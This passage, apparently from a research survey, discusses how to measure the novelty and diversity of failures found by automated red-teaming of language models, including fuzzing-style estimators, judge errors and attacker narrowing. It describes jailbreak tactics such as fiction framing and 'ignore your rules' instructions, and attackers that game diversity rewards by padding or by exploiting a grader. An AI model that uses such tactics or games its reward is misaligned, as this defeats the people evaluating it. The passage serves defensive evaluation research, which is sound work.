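The first archive is convenient for training an attacker because the program builds it during the run. But it starts empty, so a search that rediscovers all of last month's failures can score as well as one that finds only unknown ones. Seed prompts form a fixed archive, but after many small edits an attack may be far from its seed and still use the same tactic.

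*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* counts 12 of its 47 validated failures as novel. It describes the novelty score in two ways, once as an expert's rating from 1 to 10 and once as a distance from the seeds and benchmarks, but gives no formula for the distance. Another team couldn't apply the same standard to the failures it finds, so the count of 12 is hard to compare with other results.

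Perez and colleagues compared their attacker's questions with a human-written dataset. Of the top 100 noun phrases they flagged in questions that drew offensive replies, 37 did not occur in the human dataset. This is reasonable evidence that the attacker's questions covered subjects the human testers had not. It is weaker evidence of new faults, because a chatbot may mishandle two subjects for the same reason, and a larger human dataset would probably have contained some of the 37 phrases.

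A failure that is new to the field may already be known to the developer. The reverse is also common, as when a developer learns that a well-known attack works on a model released last week. Whether a failure counts as new can therefore depend on the archive it is compared with. Suppose a search of the shop's chatbot finds B1 (the misread date), then A2 (the invented gold membership) and B4 (the wrong customer's record). The engineers already know that the chatbot accepts false claims, and a public collection of attacks contains many false claims of status.

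| | Against the run so far, by wording | Against the public collection | Against the engineers' list of faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | New | Old | Old |
| B4 | Old (one date differs from B1) | New | New |

A search rewarded for novelty within the run would keep A2 and discard B4, although only B4 gives the engineers something to act on. The last column is the most useful and the hardest to fill in, because someone has to diagnose each failure before comparing it with a list of faults.

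Whether a prompt counts as new also depends on the unit of comparison. The jailbreaks in *WildTeaming at Scale* contained about six tactics each, so a new prompt may be a new combination of old tactics. It would then be new compared with an archive of whole prompts, but not with an archive of tactics. Discarding it because its tactics are old would be a mistake, since a combination of familiar parts can reveal a failure with a new cause. Suppose the shop's engineers add a program that checks only the first claim in each customer's message. The chatbot now rejects false claims about a gift card and a membership when they arrive separately, but if a customer truthfully mentions a gift card and then invents a membership, it accepts the invented membership.

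### Average distance to a growing archive

Once the archive is fixed, a score still has to turn many distances into one number. The curiosity method that Beutel and colleagues used for comparison rewards an attack *x* for its average distance from all *t* earlier attacks:

average novelty = (1/*t*) × Σ *d*(*x*, *x*ᵢ), summed over the archive

Zhao and colleagues show that this reward stops discouraging repetition as the archive grows. If an attacker sends almost the same attack twice in a row, the two scores differ by at most about 2/(*t* + 1), where *t* is the number of attacks in the archive. With 1,000 attacks, that is about 0.002. An attacker that has found one unusual attack can therefore keep sending near-copies of it and get nearly the full reward each time.

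Their remedy is to average over only the *k* nearest attacks in the archive, with *k* = 16. Suppose the archive holds 1,000 attacks and a new one has a cosine distance of 0.90 from each. The table shows the reward for sending the new attack again when the archive contains some exact copies of it.

| Copies already in the archive | Average over the whole archive | Average over the 16 nearest |
|---|---|---|
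| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 16 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.45 | 0 |

The first score takes 1,000 copies to fall by half, and the second takes eight.

The experimental evidence is weaker than the argument. Zhao and colleagues trained two versions of their attacker that differed only in whether the reward was for distance from the nearest neighbours or from the whole archive, and both succeeded about 69% of the time. The whole-archive version had the higher mean distance between attacks (0.411 against 0.391), as expected, since it was trained to increase something close to that measure. The nearest-neighbour version had a slightly higher Vendi score on embeddings (0.123 against 0.117 on the paper's scale), but the difference was smaller than the 0.012 margin on the first figure. Its lead was clearer on a Vendi score computed from word sequences (0.964 against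 0.896). Adding the nearest-neighbour reward to the curiosity method also raised all four of the paper's diversity scores at a roughly similar success rate.

The same problem affects average distance when researchers use it to report novelty. Suppose an archive consists of two equally large families of attack, 0.90 apart. A near-copy of an attack in one family has an average distance of about 0.45 from the archive. An attack unlike either family, 0.50 from both, scores only slightly higher, at 0.50. The distance to the nearest member is about 0 for the near-copy and 0.50 for the other attack, so it separates them easily.

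Like self-BLEU, nearest-neighbour novelty depends on the size of the set, because adding attacks to the archive can only bring the nearest one closer. An attack scored late in a run therefore tends to get a lower score than it would have early on, so the measurement itself causes some of the decline in novelty. Comparing two searches requires archives of the same size or, better, the same archive.

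### Why the rate of new finds falls

Searches usually find fewer new kinds of failure as they go on. Common kinds turn up first, so the rate of new finds would fall even if the target had many kinds left to find.

Suppose a target has 110 kinds of failure. Ten are common, and each makes up 9% of the failures that an attacker produces. The other hundred are rare, at 0.1% each. The chance that the next failure is of a new kind starts at 100% and drops to about 10% after 50 failures. A plot of the kinds found would then seem to be levelling off, although on average the search has found only about 15 of the 110. After 1,000 failures the chance is 3.7%, and about 37 kinds have still not been found.

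*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* reports results from a real search under different limits on the number of prompts. Its efficiency score matches the number of failures per 100 prompts, which would mean the unlimited search used about 4,700 prompts.

| Limit on prompts | Validated failures | Novel failures | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
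| 1,000 | 47 | 12 | 4.7 |
| 2,000 | 49 | 12 | 2.5 |
| None | 52 | 13 | 1.1 |

Doubling the limit added two failures but did not increase the number of novel ones. The paper also plots discoveries over 20 hours and reports that competing methods level off while its own continues to find new failures. The table suggests that the paper's method was also slowing sharply. Neither result shows whether the target was running out of failures or the search had exhausted what its mutations could produce.

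The time since the last new find is an even worse guide. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) ran the fuzzer AFL on a library that reads image files and counted the execution paths it discovered. AFL found 4,944 paths in the first 12 hours but only about 150 more in the next 12, and the estimated chance that an input would reveal a new path fell to about a ninth of its earlier value. Yet the latest new path was 18 minutes old at 12 hours and only 31 seconds old at 24 hours. Estimates based on the time since the last find could change by four orders of magnitude in seconds.

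### Estimating what is left

Böhme proposes borrowing from ecology. An ecologist who catches insects in a forest, like a software tester, sees only a sample and has to estimate how many species are missing from it. In software testing, the inputs correspond to the insects, and the species are whatever classes the tester wants to discover, such as paths or bugs. In red teaming, the species could be classes of failure.

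The most informative classes are those that have turned up only once or twice. Let *n* be the number of failures, *f*₁ the number of classes with exactly one failure (singletons) and *f*₂ the number with exactly two (doubletons). The Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing developed while breaking German codes in the Second World War, is:

chance that the next failure belongs to a new class ≈ *f*₁/*n*

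If one failure is removed from the set, its class disappears only if that failure was a singleton, meaning the only one in its class. If all the failures are independent draws from the same source, any of them can stand in for the next one, so the share of singletons estimates the chance that the next failure will belong to a new class.

If a class makes up a share *p* of the failures, the chance that it first appears as the *n*th failure is *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. The chance that it appears exactly once among *n* failures is *n* times as large, because the single appearance could come at any of *n* positions. The expected number of singletons, summed over all classes, is therefore *n* times the chance that the *n*th failure is new.

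Suppose 200 failures fall into 20 classes, 6 of which contain only one failure. The estimated chance that the next failure belongs to a new class is 6/200, or 3%. A count of six can easily be off by two or three through chance alone, so anything from 1.5% to 4.5% would be unsurprising. The chance per input is lower. If the search sent 5,000 inputs to get those 200 failures, the chance that the next input produces a failure of a new class is about 6/5,000, or 0.12%.

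A second formula, Chao1, estimates the total number of classes. If *S* classes have turned up so far:

total classes ≈ *S* + ((*n* − 1)/*n*) × *f*₁²/(2*f*₂)

If there are *R* rare classes and each turns up λ times on average in a sample of this size, the numbers of classes that turn up zero times, once and twice are about *R*e^(−λ), *R*λe^(−λ) and *R*(λ²/2)e^(−λ). Squaring the second number and dividing by twice the third gives the first, so the counts of singletons and doubletons are enough to estimate how many classes are still unseen. In the example, Chao1 gives 20 + 0.995 × 36/6, or about 26 classes, so about six are still unseen.

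The argument depends on the rare classes being about equally rare. If they aren't, Chao1 tends to underestimate the number of classes, so ecologists treat it as a lower bound. For the target with 110 kinds of failure, the average counts of singletons and doubletons after 50 failures give an estimate of about 26 kinds, because some of the doubletons come from the common kinds. After 1,000 failures, the common kinds have all appeared many times, and the estimate is 110.

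Another formula in Böhme's survey predicts the return on further searching. With *f*₀ for the estimated number of unseen classes, *m* more failures should add:

new classes ≈ *f*₀ × [1 − (1 − *f*₁/(*n* × *f*₀ + *f*₁))ᵐ]

With *f*₀ = 6, another 200 failures should reveal about four of the six missing classes. Ecologists usually advise against predicting beyond twice the original sample size, which this example reaches.

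### The estimate depends on the classes

All of these formulas take the classes as given. Regrouping the same 200 failures changes the answer completely.

| How the 200 failures are grouped | Classes | Singletons | Chance that the next is new | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classes | 20 | 6 | 3% | 26 |
| The six singletons merged into one class | 15 | 0 | 0% | 15 |
| Every failure in its own class | 200 | 200 | 100% | About 20,000 |

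(The last row uses the version of Chao1 for sets without doubletons, which replaces *f*₁²/(2*f*₂) with *f*₁(*f*₁ − 1)/2.)

In the second row, the search appears to have found everything. Merging the six failures is right if they share a cause, but grouping them under "other" or raising a clustering threshold until they joined would give the same 0%. The figure estimates remaining causes only if the classes are causes, which they almost never are for language models.

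Labelling errors have a large effect because the formulas rely on the smallest classes. If a model gives a new name to a tactic it has already recorded, one failure from a large class becomes a false singleton. This raises the estimated total from 26 to 29. Ecologists have the same difficulty. Böhme cites a study in which taxonomic experts were right only 60% of the time when asked whether two photographs showed the same species of bumblebee.

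### When the search has found no failures

The same method can set an upper limit on the chance of a failure when a search hasn't found any. AFL ran on the image library for a week without producing a crash. If no class mixes crashing and harmless inputs, any input that crashes the program must belong to a class that AFL hasn't found. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that the Good-Turing estimate is then an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes an error. After 24 hours, AFL had run 124.8 million inputs and found 95 paths that only one input had taken, which gives a bound of about 8 in 10 million.

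Applying this to a chatbot would require classes for all replies, including harmless ones, and *n* would be the number of inputs. The condition about mixing would be hard to meet. If the classes were clusters of similar prompts, a prompt that the model refuses could share a cluster with one that it answers, which would invalidate the bound. A model may also refuse a prompt on one attempt and answer it on the next. Böhme's framework requires the same input to always belong to the same class, but suggests treating a program's random choices as part of the input. Each sampled chatbot reply would then count as a separate test.

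### When the search learns from its finds

The formulas assume that each class's share stays the same throughout the search. This holds for an attacker that samples from fixed instructions, such as the untrained attacker of Perez and colleagues, but not for most newer red-teaming methods, which choose what to try next based on what has worked.

AFL adapts as well. When an input takes a new path, AFL stores it and mutates it later, which makes it more likely to find similar new paths. On the image library, the number of paths seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000 just before six hours, but it then rose quickly and was close to 5,000 by 12 hours. A forecast of code coverage missed a similar jump early in the run. Ten minutes in, the formula predicted that AFL would have executed 71.7% of the program's statements after 15 minutes, but it had executed 83.3%.

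The estimated total changed too. The estimates for 12 and 24 hours below are calculated from Böhme's counts.

| Time | Paths found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 4,944 | About 6,370 |
| 24 hours | About 5,100 | About 5,200 |
| 7 days | 5,392 | 5,408 |

At 24 hours, AFL seemed to have found 98% of the paths it could reach, and Böhme suggests that a tester should probably stop there. By the end of the week, it had found nearly 200 more paths than the total estimated at 24 hours. Measured against the final estimate, the 98% was about 94%. That is fairly accurate for a formula that uses only a few counts, and the error is consistent with the estimate being a lower bound. But the missing 6% could matter a great deal to someone looking for a rare fault.

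Böhme argues that the bias fades over time because new paths become rarer, so AFL changes its behaviour less and less and eventually mutates the same stored inputs repeatedly. In a test with ten 100-hour runs on each of six programs, the estimates became more accurate as the runs went on. However, *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) reports that one later study found that existing methods significantly underestimate the risk of undiscovered bugs in such searches, and that another developed a way to predict the rate of discovery that allows for the adaptive bias.

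There is less reason to expect the bias to fade when the attackers are language models, because training can keep changing them throughout the run. The direction of the error depends on what they learn. The table starts from the same 20 classes as before and shows how four ways of searching for or recording failures would affect the estimates without changing the target.

| Search | Failures | Singletons | Doubletons | Chance that the next is new | Estimated total |
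|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacker | 200 | 6 | 3 | 3% | 26 |
| Then repeats its commonest failure 800 times | 1,000 | 6 | 3 | 0.6% | 26 |
| Makes one near-copy of every failure | 400 | 0 | 6 | 0% | 20 |
| Keeps only one failure per class | 20 | 20 | 0 | 100% | About 200 |

The second row resembles an attacker trained only for success, like the one that kept generating questions about being invisible. The 0.6% is an average over the attacker's behavior before and after it narrowed. The chance of a new class was about 3% before, and is practically zero now that the attacker sends only one type of attack. Chao1 stays at 26 because adding to a class that is already large doesn't change the counts of singletons and doubletons.

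In the third row, every class appears at least twice because the program followed up each success with a variant. The formulas wrongly count these near-copies as independent finds, so the search appears complete. Many methods mutate their successes this way, so this is probably the error to worry about most.

The fourth row applies to archives that store one example per class, like the grid in Rainbow Teaming, and to sets with duplicates removed. The formulas need repeats, which these collections lack. Rewarding an attacker for avoiding its earlier finds would also reduce repeats, causing a milder version of the same error.

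A developer can avoid most of these problems by freezing the attacker at the end of the search, drawing new, independent inputs from it with no follow-ups, and classifying every failure they produce, including duplicates. The estimates then describe what that attacker would find if it continued unchanged.

Estimates based on the rate of new finds apply only to the attacker that produced those finds. Böhme stresses that the estimates cover only inputs the fuzzer can generate, and compares the problem to a survey of the world's rainforests that omits Madagascar, where many species live that exist nowhere else. An attacker that writes only single messages in English can stop finding new failures even though the target has many others in long conversations or in other languages.

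The judge also limits what a search can find, because a failure is recorded only if the judge detects it. In their main experiments, Zhao and colleagues used a classifier trained to detect toxic language as the judge. When they replaced it with Llama Guard 2, which covers more kinds of harm, their method began to find attacks related to cybersecurity, which had not appeared before. Even if the rate of new finds had fallen to zero under the first judge, that would not have revealed the missing category.

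## How can the scores rise when nothing new has been found?

A diversity or novelty score can go up because a search has found new kinds of failure, but also because the messages changed in ways that don't matter, the score covers a different selection of messages, or the scoring method changed. Set A is useful for showing this because all four of its failures come from one fault: the shop's chatbot accepts any false claim a customer makes. In every example below, a score improves even though that is still the only fault.

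### Changes to the messages

**Irrelevant text.** In A2, a customer invents a gold membership to get a postage refund. Four identical copies of A2 have a self-BLEU of 1. Suppose each copy gains a different eleven-word sentence, one about the weather, one about football and so on. If the added sentences share no words with A2 or each other, only 11 of each message's 22 words occur in the other messages, so self-BLEU-1 falls to 0.5. With 33 added words per copy, it falls to 0.25.

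Embedding distance can rise as well. Suppose the encoder gives the request and the added sentence equal weight, and the added sentences have nothing in common. Every pair of messages then has a similarity of 0.5, and the Vendi score of the four messages is 2.9, so one request sent four times counts as almost three different messages. Some encoders place long texts closer together, which would offset part of this increase.

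The most direct check is to delete the added sentence and resend the rest. If the chatbot still refunds the postage, the sentence was not part of the attack, and the score should use the shorter message. If there are too many messages to test this way, an analyst can group them by length and compare two searches within each group. This check is weaker because it groups a message that needs all its words with a shorter one padded to a similar length.

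Applying the same tactic to a new topic mainly raises embedding scores and topic coverage. Suppose a fifth customer falsely claims, "This kettle has a lifetime guarantee, so send another one." If every pair of the five messages has a similarity of 0.20, the Vendi score rises from 3.8 to 4.7 with the new message. Beutel and colleagues give a real example in which two attacks ask for the same kind of satirical article about different harms.

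Comparing only messages that share a goal removes the effect of topic. Another check is to build a baseline from the suspected tactic. A program could combine a false claim with a request, fill in random products from the shop's catalogue, and keep the messages that still cause a failure. If these messages score as high as Set A, then Set A's score is not evidence that it contains more than one tactic. This check requires somebody to suspect the tactic first.

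**Paraphrase and translation** mostly affect scores based on wording. "Premium shoppers like us never pay shipping, so return that fee" has no word in common with A2, so the pair has a self-BLEU of 0. A French version would share hardly any words with either. The paraphrase and the French version would also look new if their wording were compared with an archive's, and an encoder trained only on English might place the French version far from the other two.

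To find the score that a single failure can reach through rewording alone, researchers can paraphrase one confirmed failure many times, keep the versions that still work, and score a sample of them as large as the set under study. They should translate any versions in other languages back into one language before scoring. If the paraphrases of A2 have an average distance of 0.15, a search's score of 0.18 is very little evidence that it found different failures. Set A, with an average distance of 0.80, would easily pass this test because its messages differ in topic. A set should therefore be compared with two baselines, one made by paraphrasing and one made by changing the topic.

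### Changes to what is counted

**Failed attempts.** Suppose an attacker sends A2 ten times and asks thirty ordinary questions, on topics such as parking and opening hours, which the chatbot answers correctly. If each question is 0.80 from every other message, the mean pairwise distance is 0.75 for all forty messages but 0 for the ten failures alone.

The effect is smaller in real searches, but consistent. In the follow-up to his study of attackers that lose variety, Tava compared the distance among successful attacks with the distance among all valid attacks on the same goals. The successful ones were closer together in all 72 comparisons, which came from three training runs. Counting the failed attempts made the attacks look 15% to 37% more varied over the first three rounds of attacker training, depending on the run.

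Scoring only the failures avoids this. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) scores only the messages whose replies a judge rates above a toxicity cut-off, and repeats this for a range of cut-offs. Against one target, messages from an attacker trained without a novelty reward had high embedding diversity, but few of them passed any but the lowest cut-offs. A diversity score at a strict cut-off should therefore come with the number of messages used to calculate it.

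**Judge errors.** If the judge in the shop example wrongly flags three of the thirty correct answers, the set of "failures" grows to thirteen and its mean distance rises from 0 to 0.34. False alarms are especially likely to raise diversity because they can occur on any subject, while real failures tend to cluster around whatever triggers them.

This may have happened to Hong and colleagues with Llama 2, which its developers had trained to avoid toxic replies. They report 196 prompts that drew toxic replies and print four in the main text. These four are innocent questions about medicine, cooking, parents and college football. The model politely insists that each question makes no sense, in one case because college football doesn't exist. The judge gave these replies toxicity probabilities of 51% to 94%. They are bad answers, but most readers wouldn't call them toxic. Four examples can't show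 how many of the other 192 are similar.

Zhao and colleagues print six example attacks on two Llama models, all from an attacker they rewarded only for success. The models refused every time, but the judge scored all six replies above the 50% cut-off for a successful attack.

The best check is to have a person confirm the failures before computing diversity. Using a second judge that played no part in training takes less human work. When Zhao and colleagues rescored their attacks with another classifier, the attacker rewarded only for success had a much lower success rate than under the judge used in its training. The drop was generally smaller for attackers with more moderate success rates. Two judges trained on similar data could still make the same mistakes.

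A larger sample can raise a score even when the attacker hasn't changed. If an attacker picks one of Set A's four topics at random for each message, four messages will cover 2.7 topics on average and twenty will cover almost exactly four. Cluster counts and Vendi scores also tend to grow with sample size. Self-BLEU and nearest-neighbour distance instead make the larger set look more repetitive, so which of two searches looks better can depend on the score used when their sample sizes differ. Comparing random subsets of equal size, as Lee and colleagues did for self-BLEU, removes the effect of sample size.

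### Changes to the scoring method

Deleting messages from the archive can make an old failure look new. Suppose the archive contains all of Set A and the search returns A2 again. The distance to the nearest archived message is 0. If somebody deletes A2 from the archive, the distance rises to 0.80.

An archive can also be incomplete by design. Hong and colleagues compared each new message with everything their attacker had written during training. When Beutel and colleagues rebuilt the method for comparison, they used only the last ten batches of attacks, so their attacker could in principle repeat an attack after ten batches and earn the full novelty reward again. A simple test is to mix known failures in with the new ones before scoring. If the known failures score as novel, the archive is missing something. Researchers should also fix the archive's contents before the search starts and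 report its size.

**A different encoder.** Switching encoders can change a score severalfold, as it did for the Reddit comments. Set A might have an average distance of 0.80 with one encoder and 0.10 with another. Researchers comparing two searches should therefore use the same encoder for both. If they rewarded distance under that encoder during training, they should also report at least one score from a different encoder.

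**Lowering the cluster threshold can raise the count.** Adding two paraphrases of each message to Set A gives it twelve messages. If versions of the same message are 0.10 apart and all other pairs are 0.80 apart, a distance threshold of 0.20 gives four clusters and a threshold of 0.05 gives twelve. (Some papers set a minimum similarity instead, so raising the threshold has this effect.) Researchers can report the count over the whole range of thresholds. They can also use the paraphrase baseline to choose a less arbitrary threshold, the smallest one that puts nearly all the paraphrases of one failure into one cluster. Here that would give four clusters, which is closer than twelve to the correct count of one.

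Finer categories can raise the score without any new fault being found. Set A fills one category if the list has an entry for false claims, but it fills four of the five categories on the engineers' list of subjects. If the engineers then split each subject by whether the customer wants money or something else, the same fault can fill eight categories, provided that a few reworded versions of Set A cover both kinds of request.

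Finer categories don't necessarily raise coverage, because the list gets longer too. If the search doesn't return the reworded versions, Set A fills four of ten categories, and coverage falls from 80% to 40%. Readers can't see this drop if a paper reports only the number of filled categories. Reporting the length of the list as well, and repeating the count with broader categories, shows whether one search's lead over another depends on how fine the categories are.

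### When the score becomes the reward

If training rewards an attacker for a diversity score, the attacker can learn any of these ways of raising the score without anyone intending it. Training reinforces whatever raises the reward, and adding a sentence about football to an attack is usually easier than finding a second fault.

The curiosity-driven attacker of Hong and colleagues is the best-known example. For a message *x* and a reply *y*, it maximises the average of:

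reward = *R*(*y*) − *β* × *D* − *λ*₁ × log π(*x*) + *λ*₂ × *B*₁(*x*) + *λ*₃ × *B*₂(*x*)

- *R*(*y*) is the judge's score for how toxic the reply is.
- *D* measures how far the attacker has drifted from the language model it started as. Subtracting it discourages gibberish.
- π(*x*) is the probability that the attacker would write this message. Its logarithm is more negative for unlikely messages, so this term, called an entropy bonus, rewards randomness.
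- *B*₁(*x*) is minus the message's self-BLEU against all earlier messages, summed over several sequence lengths.
- *B*₂(*x*) is minus its cosine similarity to the earlier messages, also summed.

The weights *β* and *λ* set the balance between the terms. The entropy bonus ignores earlier messages, so an attacker could earn it by choosing at random among the same few messages. The last two terms compare each message with earlier ones, so a repeated message scores lower.

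The attacker was GPT-2, a small model with 137 million parameters. In one test, it added a few words to the beginning of a film review, and the target continued the text. The curiosity-driven attacker drew about as many toxic replies as other trained attackers and scored higher on both self-BLEU and embedding diversity. Against two instruction-following models, it drew more toxic replies than the others, and its messages were also more diverse. Hong and colleagues suggest that exploration helped more against these models because effective messages were harder to find.

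They also tried simpler remedies. Sampling the attacker's words more randomly raised diversity, but by much less. A stronger penalty for drift raised diversity but lowered success. A competing method, which rewarded varied replies from the target, did not produce equally varied messages.

The diversity results are partly circular, because the attacker's reward and its final evaluation both used self-BLEU and embedding similarity. In a more informative experiment, adding only the self-BLEU reward also raised embedding diversity, which that version of the attacker had not been trained to increase. Real variety could explain this result, but so could irrelevant text, which can improve both scores. Beutel and colleagues saw uniform attacks from their version of the attacker, which is a reason for caution.

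Beutel and colleagues' own attacker, which they rewarded for differing from its earlier attempts, could easily raise its diversity by adding arbitrary text, the first route described above. They considered such attacks less meaningfully different, and preferred short, simple ones because ordinary people are more likely to come across them. They therefore multiplied the reward by a length factor:

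reward = success × similarity to the example × diversity × length factor

The similarity term applies only to the first attempt at a goal, and the diversity term only to later ones. The length factor is about 1 for attacks up to a length of 100, 0.75 at 150, and about 0.5 from 200 onwards. Hong and colleagues add their terms, but multiplying has the advantage that an unsuccessful attack gets no credit for being unusual.

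Padding can still raise the reward despite the penalty. It does so whenever the extra text more than doubles the rest of the reward, and the penalty stops growing beyond a length of 200. A short addition adds little to the penalty at any length, which may explain the slang and chatty remarks in some of the printed attacks.

### An attacker rewarded only for success

Tava's first study shows what happens to a diversity score that is not part of the reward. The attacker, a 14-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen2.5, wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 goals. Each attack received a reward of 1 if the judge counted the target's reply as a failure and 0 otherwise, and training made the more successful attacks in each group of 16 more likely. After every two attacker updates, the target was trained on the attacks that had worked. Each of the three runs had 24 attacker updates and 12 target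 updates.

After each update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 other goals. Tava compared their spread with that of the untrained attacker's attacks:

retention ratio = Σ *d*(*g*, now) / Σ *d*(*g*, untrained), each summed over the goals *g*

Here *d*(*g*) is the mean cosine distance between the valid attacks written for goal *g*. A ratio of 1 means the attacker has kept its original spread, and 0.75 means it has lost a quarter of it.

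In two of the three runs, the ratio rose at first, reaching 1.41 after one update in one run and 1.66 after two updates in the other. But the ratio includes failed attacks, and almost all the attacks were still failing at that point. A developer who had stopped the run that reached 1.66 there could have announced a 66% gain in diversity, yet six updates later the first attempt in that run still succeeded on only 4% of the goals. The ratio also varied much more between runs early on, with a standard deviation across the three runs of 0.30 over the first two updates, compared with 0.03 over the last four.

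By the end, the ratios were 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63, although the attacker succeeded far more often than at the start. With eight attempts per goal, every run reached 100% success, so the usual success measure would not have shown that the attacks had narrowed.

Matching the attacks by length gave final ratios of 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. Tava had decided in advance to count a run as less diverse only if the whole 95% interval was below 0.75, and none of the length-matched intervals was. He added the length-matched measure after completing the original design, and it doesn't replace the main result.

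The tactic labels suggest that the attacker changed its approach as it narrowed. The table pools the three runs.

| Most similar tactic description | Untrained attacker (20 successes) | First three updates (541) | Last three updates (5,616) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the content in another format | 65% | 53% | 16% |
| Presents the request as fiction or a hypothetical | 0% | 14% | 63% |
| Tells the target to ignore its rules | 30% | 17% | 8% |
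| Builds a harmless-looking scenario around the request | 0% | 10% | 11% |
| Three other tactics combined | 5% | 5% | 2% |

The runs differed widely, which the pooled figures do not show. In one run, the fiction tactic accounted for 79% of successes at the last update. In another, it accounted for 32%, and three other tactics accounted for 17% to 30% each. Yet the retention ratios of these two runs at that update were 0.64 and 0.62. The distance score did not distinguish an attacker that relied mainly on one tactic from one that used four. This comparison is only suggestive, because the labels come from the same encoder as the distances, cover different goals, and have not been checked by a human.

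Removing near-copies wouldn't have revealed the narrowing either. The share of attacks that were near-copies of another attack on the same goal rose from at most 5% to between 13% and 21%, so most attacks would still have counted as unique.

### Where the follow-up traces the narrowing

Tava's second study traces the loss of variety to the reward for success, which favours repeating whatever already works.

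To test other explanations, Tava ran the training once as before, once with a target that never changed, and once with half the learning rate, which makes each update smaller.

| Training | Retention ratio after 12 updates | After 24 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Target also trained | 0.891 | 0.552 |
| Target never changed | 0.496 | 0.519 |
| Target also trained, half learning rate | 0.995 | 0.705 |

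The attacker narrowed its range of attacks sooner when the target didn't change, so the target's learning to resist other attacks can't explain the narrowing. Smaller updates slowed the narrowing but didn't stop it. Tava also ruled out the random selection of attacks for each update as the cause, since the selected attacks were as varied as the full set.

The evidence for the reward's effect is only correlational. Each version ran only once, and the first two already differed by 0.16 after two updates, before their set-ups had diverged. Tava didn't measure whether an update made particular successful attacks more likely, and didn't try a different reward. Some attacks may also succeed because the judge is biased towards them, rather than because the target is weak against them.

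Two scores in the follow-up also failed to reflect the change. In the last four updates of the ordinary version, between 83% and 88% of the attacks began with the same four words. Yet a score based on shared three-word sequences barely moved from its starting value of about 0.95, where 1 means no overlap. Two 50-word attacks contain 48 three-word sequences each. If they share only their first four words, they have two sequences in common out of 94 different ones, so the distance between them is still 0.98.

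In one of the earlier runs, successful and failed attacks together became more evenly spread over the tactic labels, which would count as an improvement if only evenness were reported. But over the same period, the average distance between attacks with the same label and goal fell from 0.208 to 0.130.

### Gaming, pressure and innocent choices

A score can be misleading without anyone intending it. Deliberate gaming means picking a setting because it makes the result look better, for example by trying five encoders and reporting the highest score. Readers can rarely tell from the final score that this has happened. Choosing when to stop can also change the score substantially, since one of Tava's runs went from a retention ratio of 0.66 to 0.83 within two updates. The main protection is to write down the settings before the search and label anything added later, as Tava did with the length-matched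 ratio. None of the results in this section gives good reason to suspect deliberate gaming.

Training can inflate a score without anyone intending it. Beutel and colleagues didn't want padded attacks, and their attacker had no concept of cheating, but training rewarded padding. The typical sign is a rewarded score that improves far more than a similar score that training never used. Penalising one way of inflating the score may lead the attacker to another, so researchers need to repeat the comparison after adding a penalty. Beutel and colleagues also warn that an attacker can succeed by exploiting a weakness in the grader instead of the target.

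Innocent choices that can raise the scores include unequal samples, a default clustering threshold and an archive that happens to be small. These are the easiest causes to detect, because anyone who has the messages can rescore them with other settings without retraining anything. But outsiders often can't get the messages. Tava keeps the attacks and replies private for safety reasons and publishes only numerical summaries, so outsiders can't rescore the messages with a second encoder or have people check the tactic labels. Giving a few outside reviewers confidential access would allow both checks without publishing the attacks.
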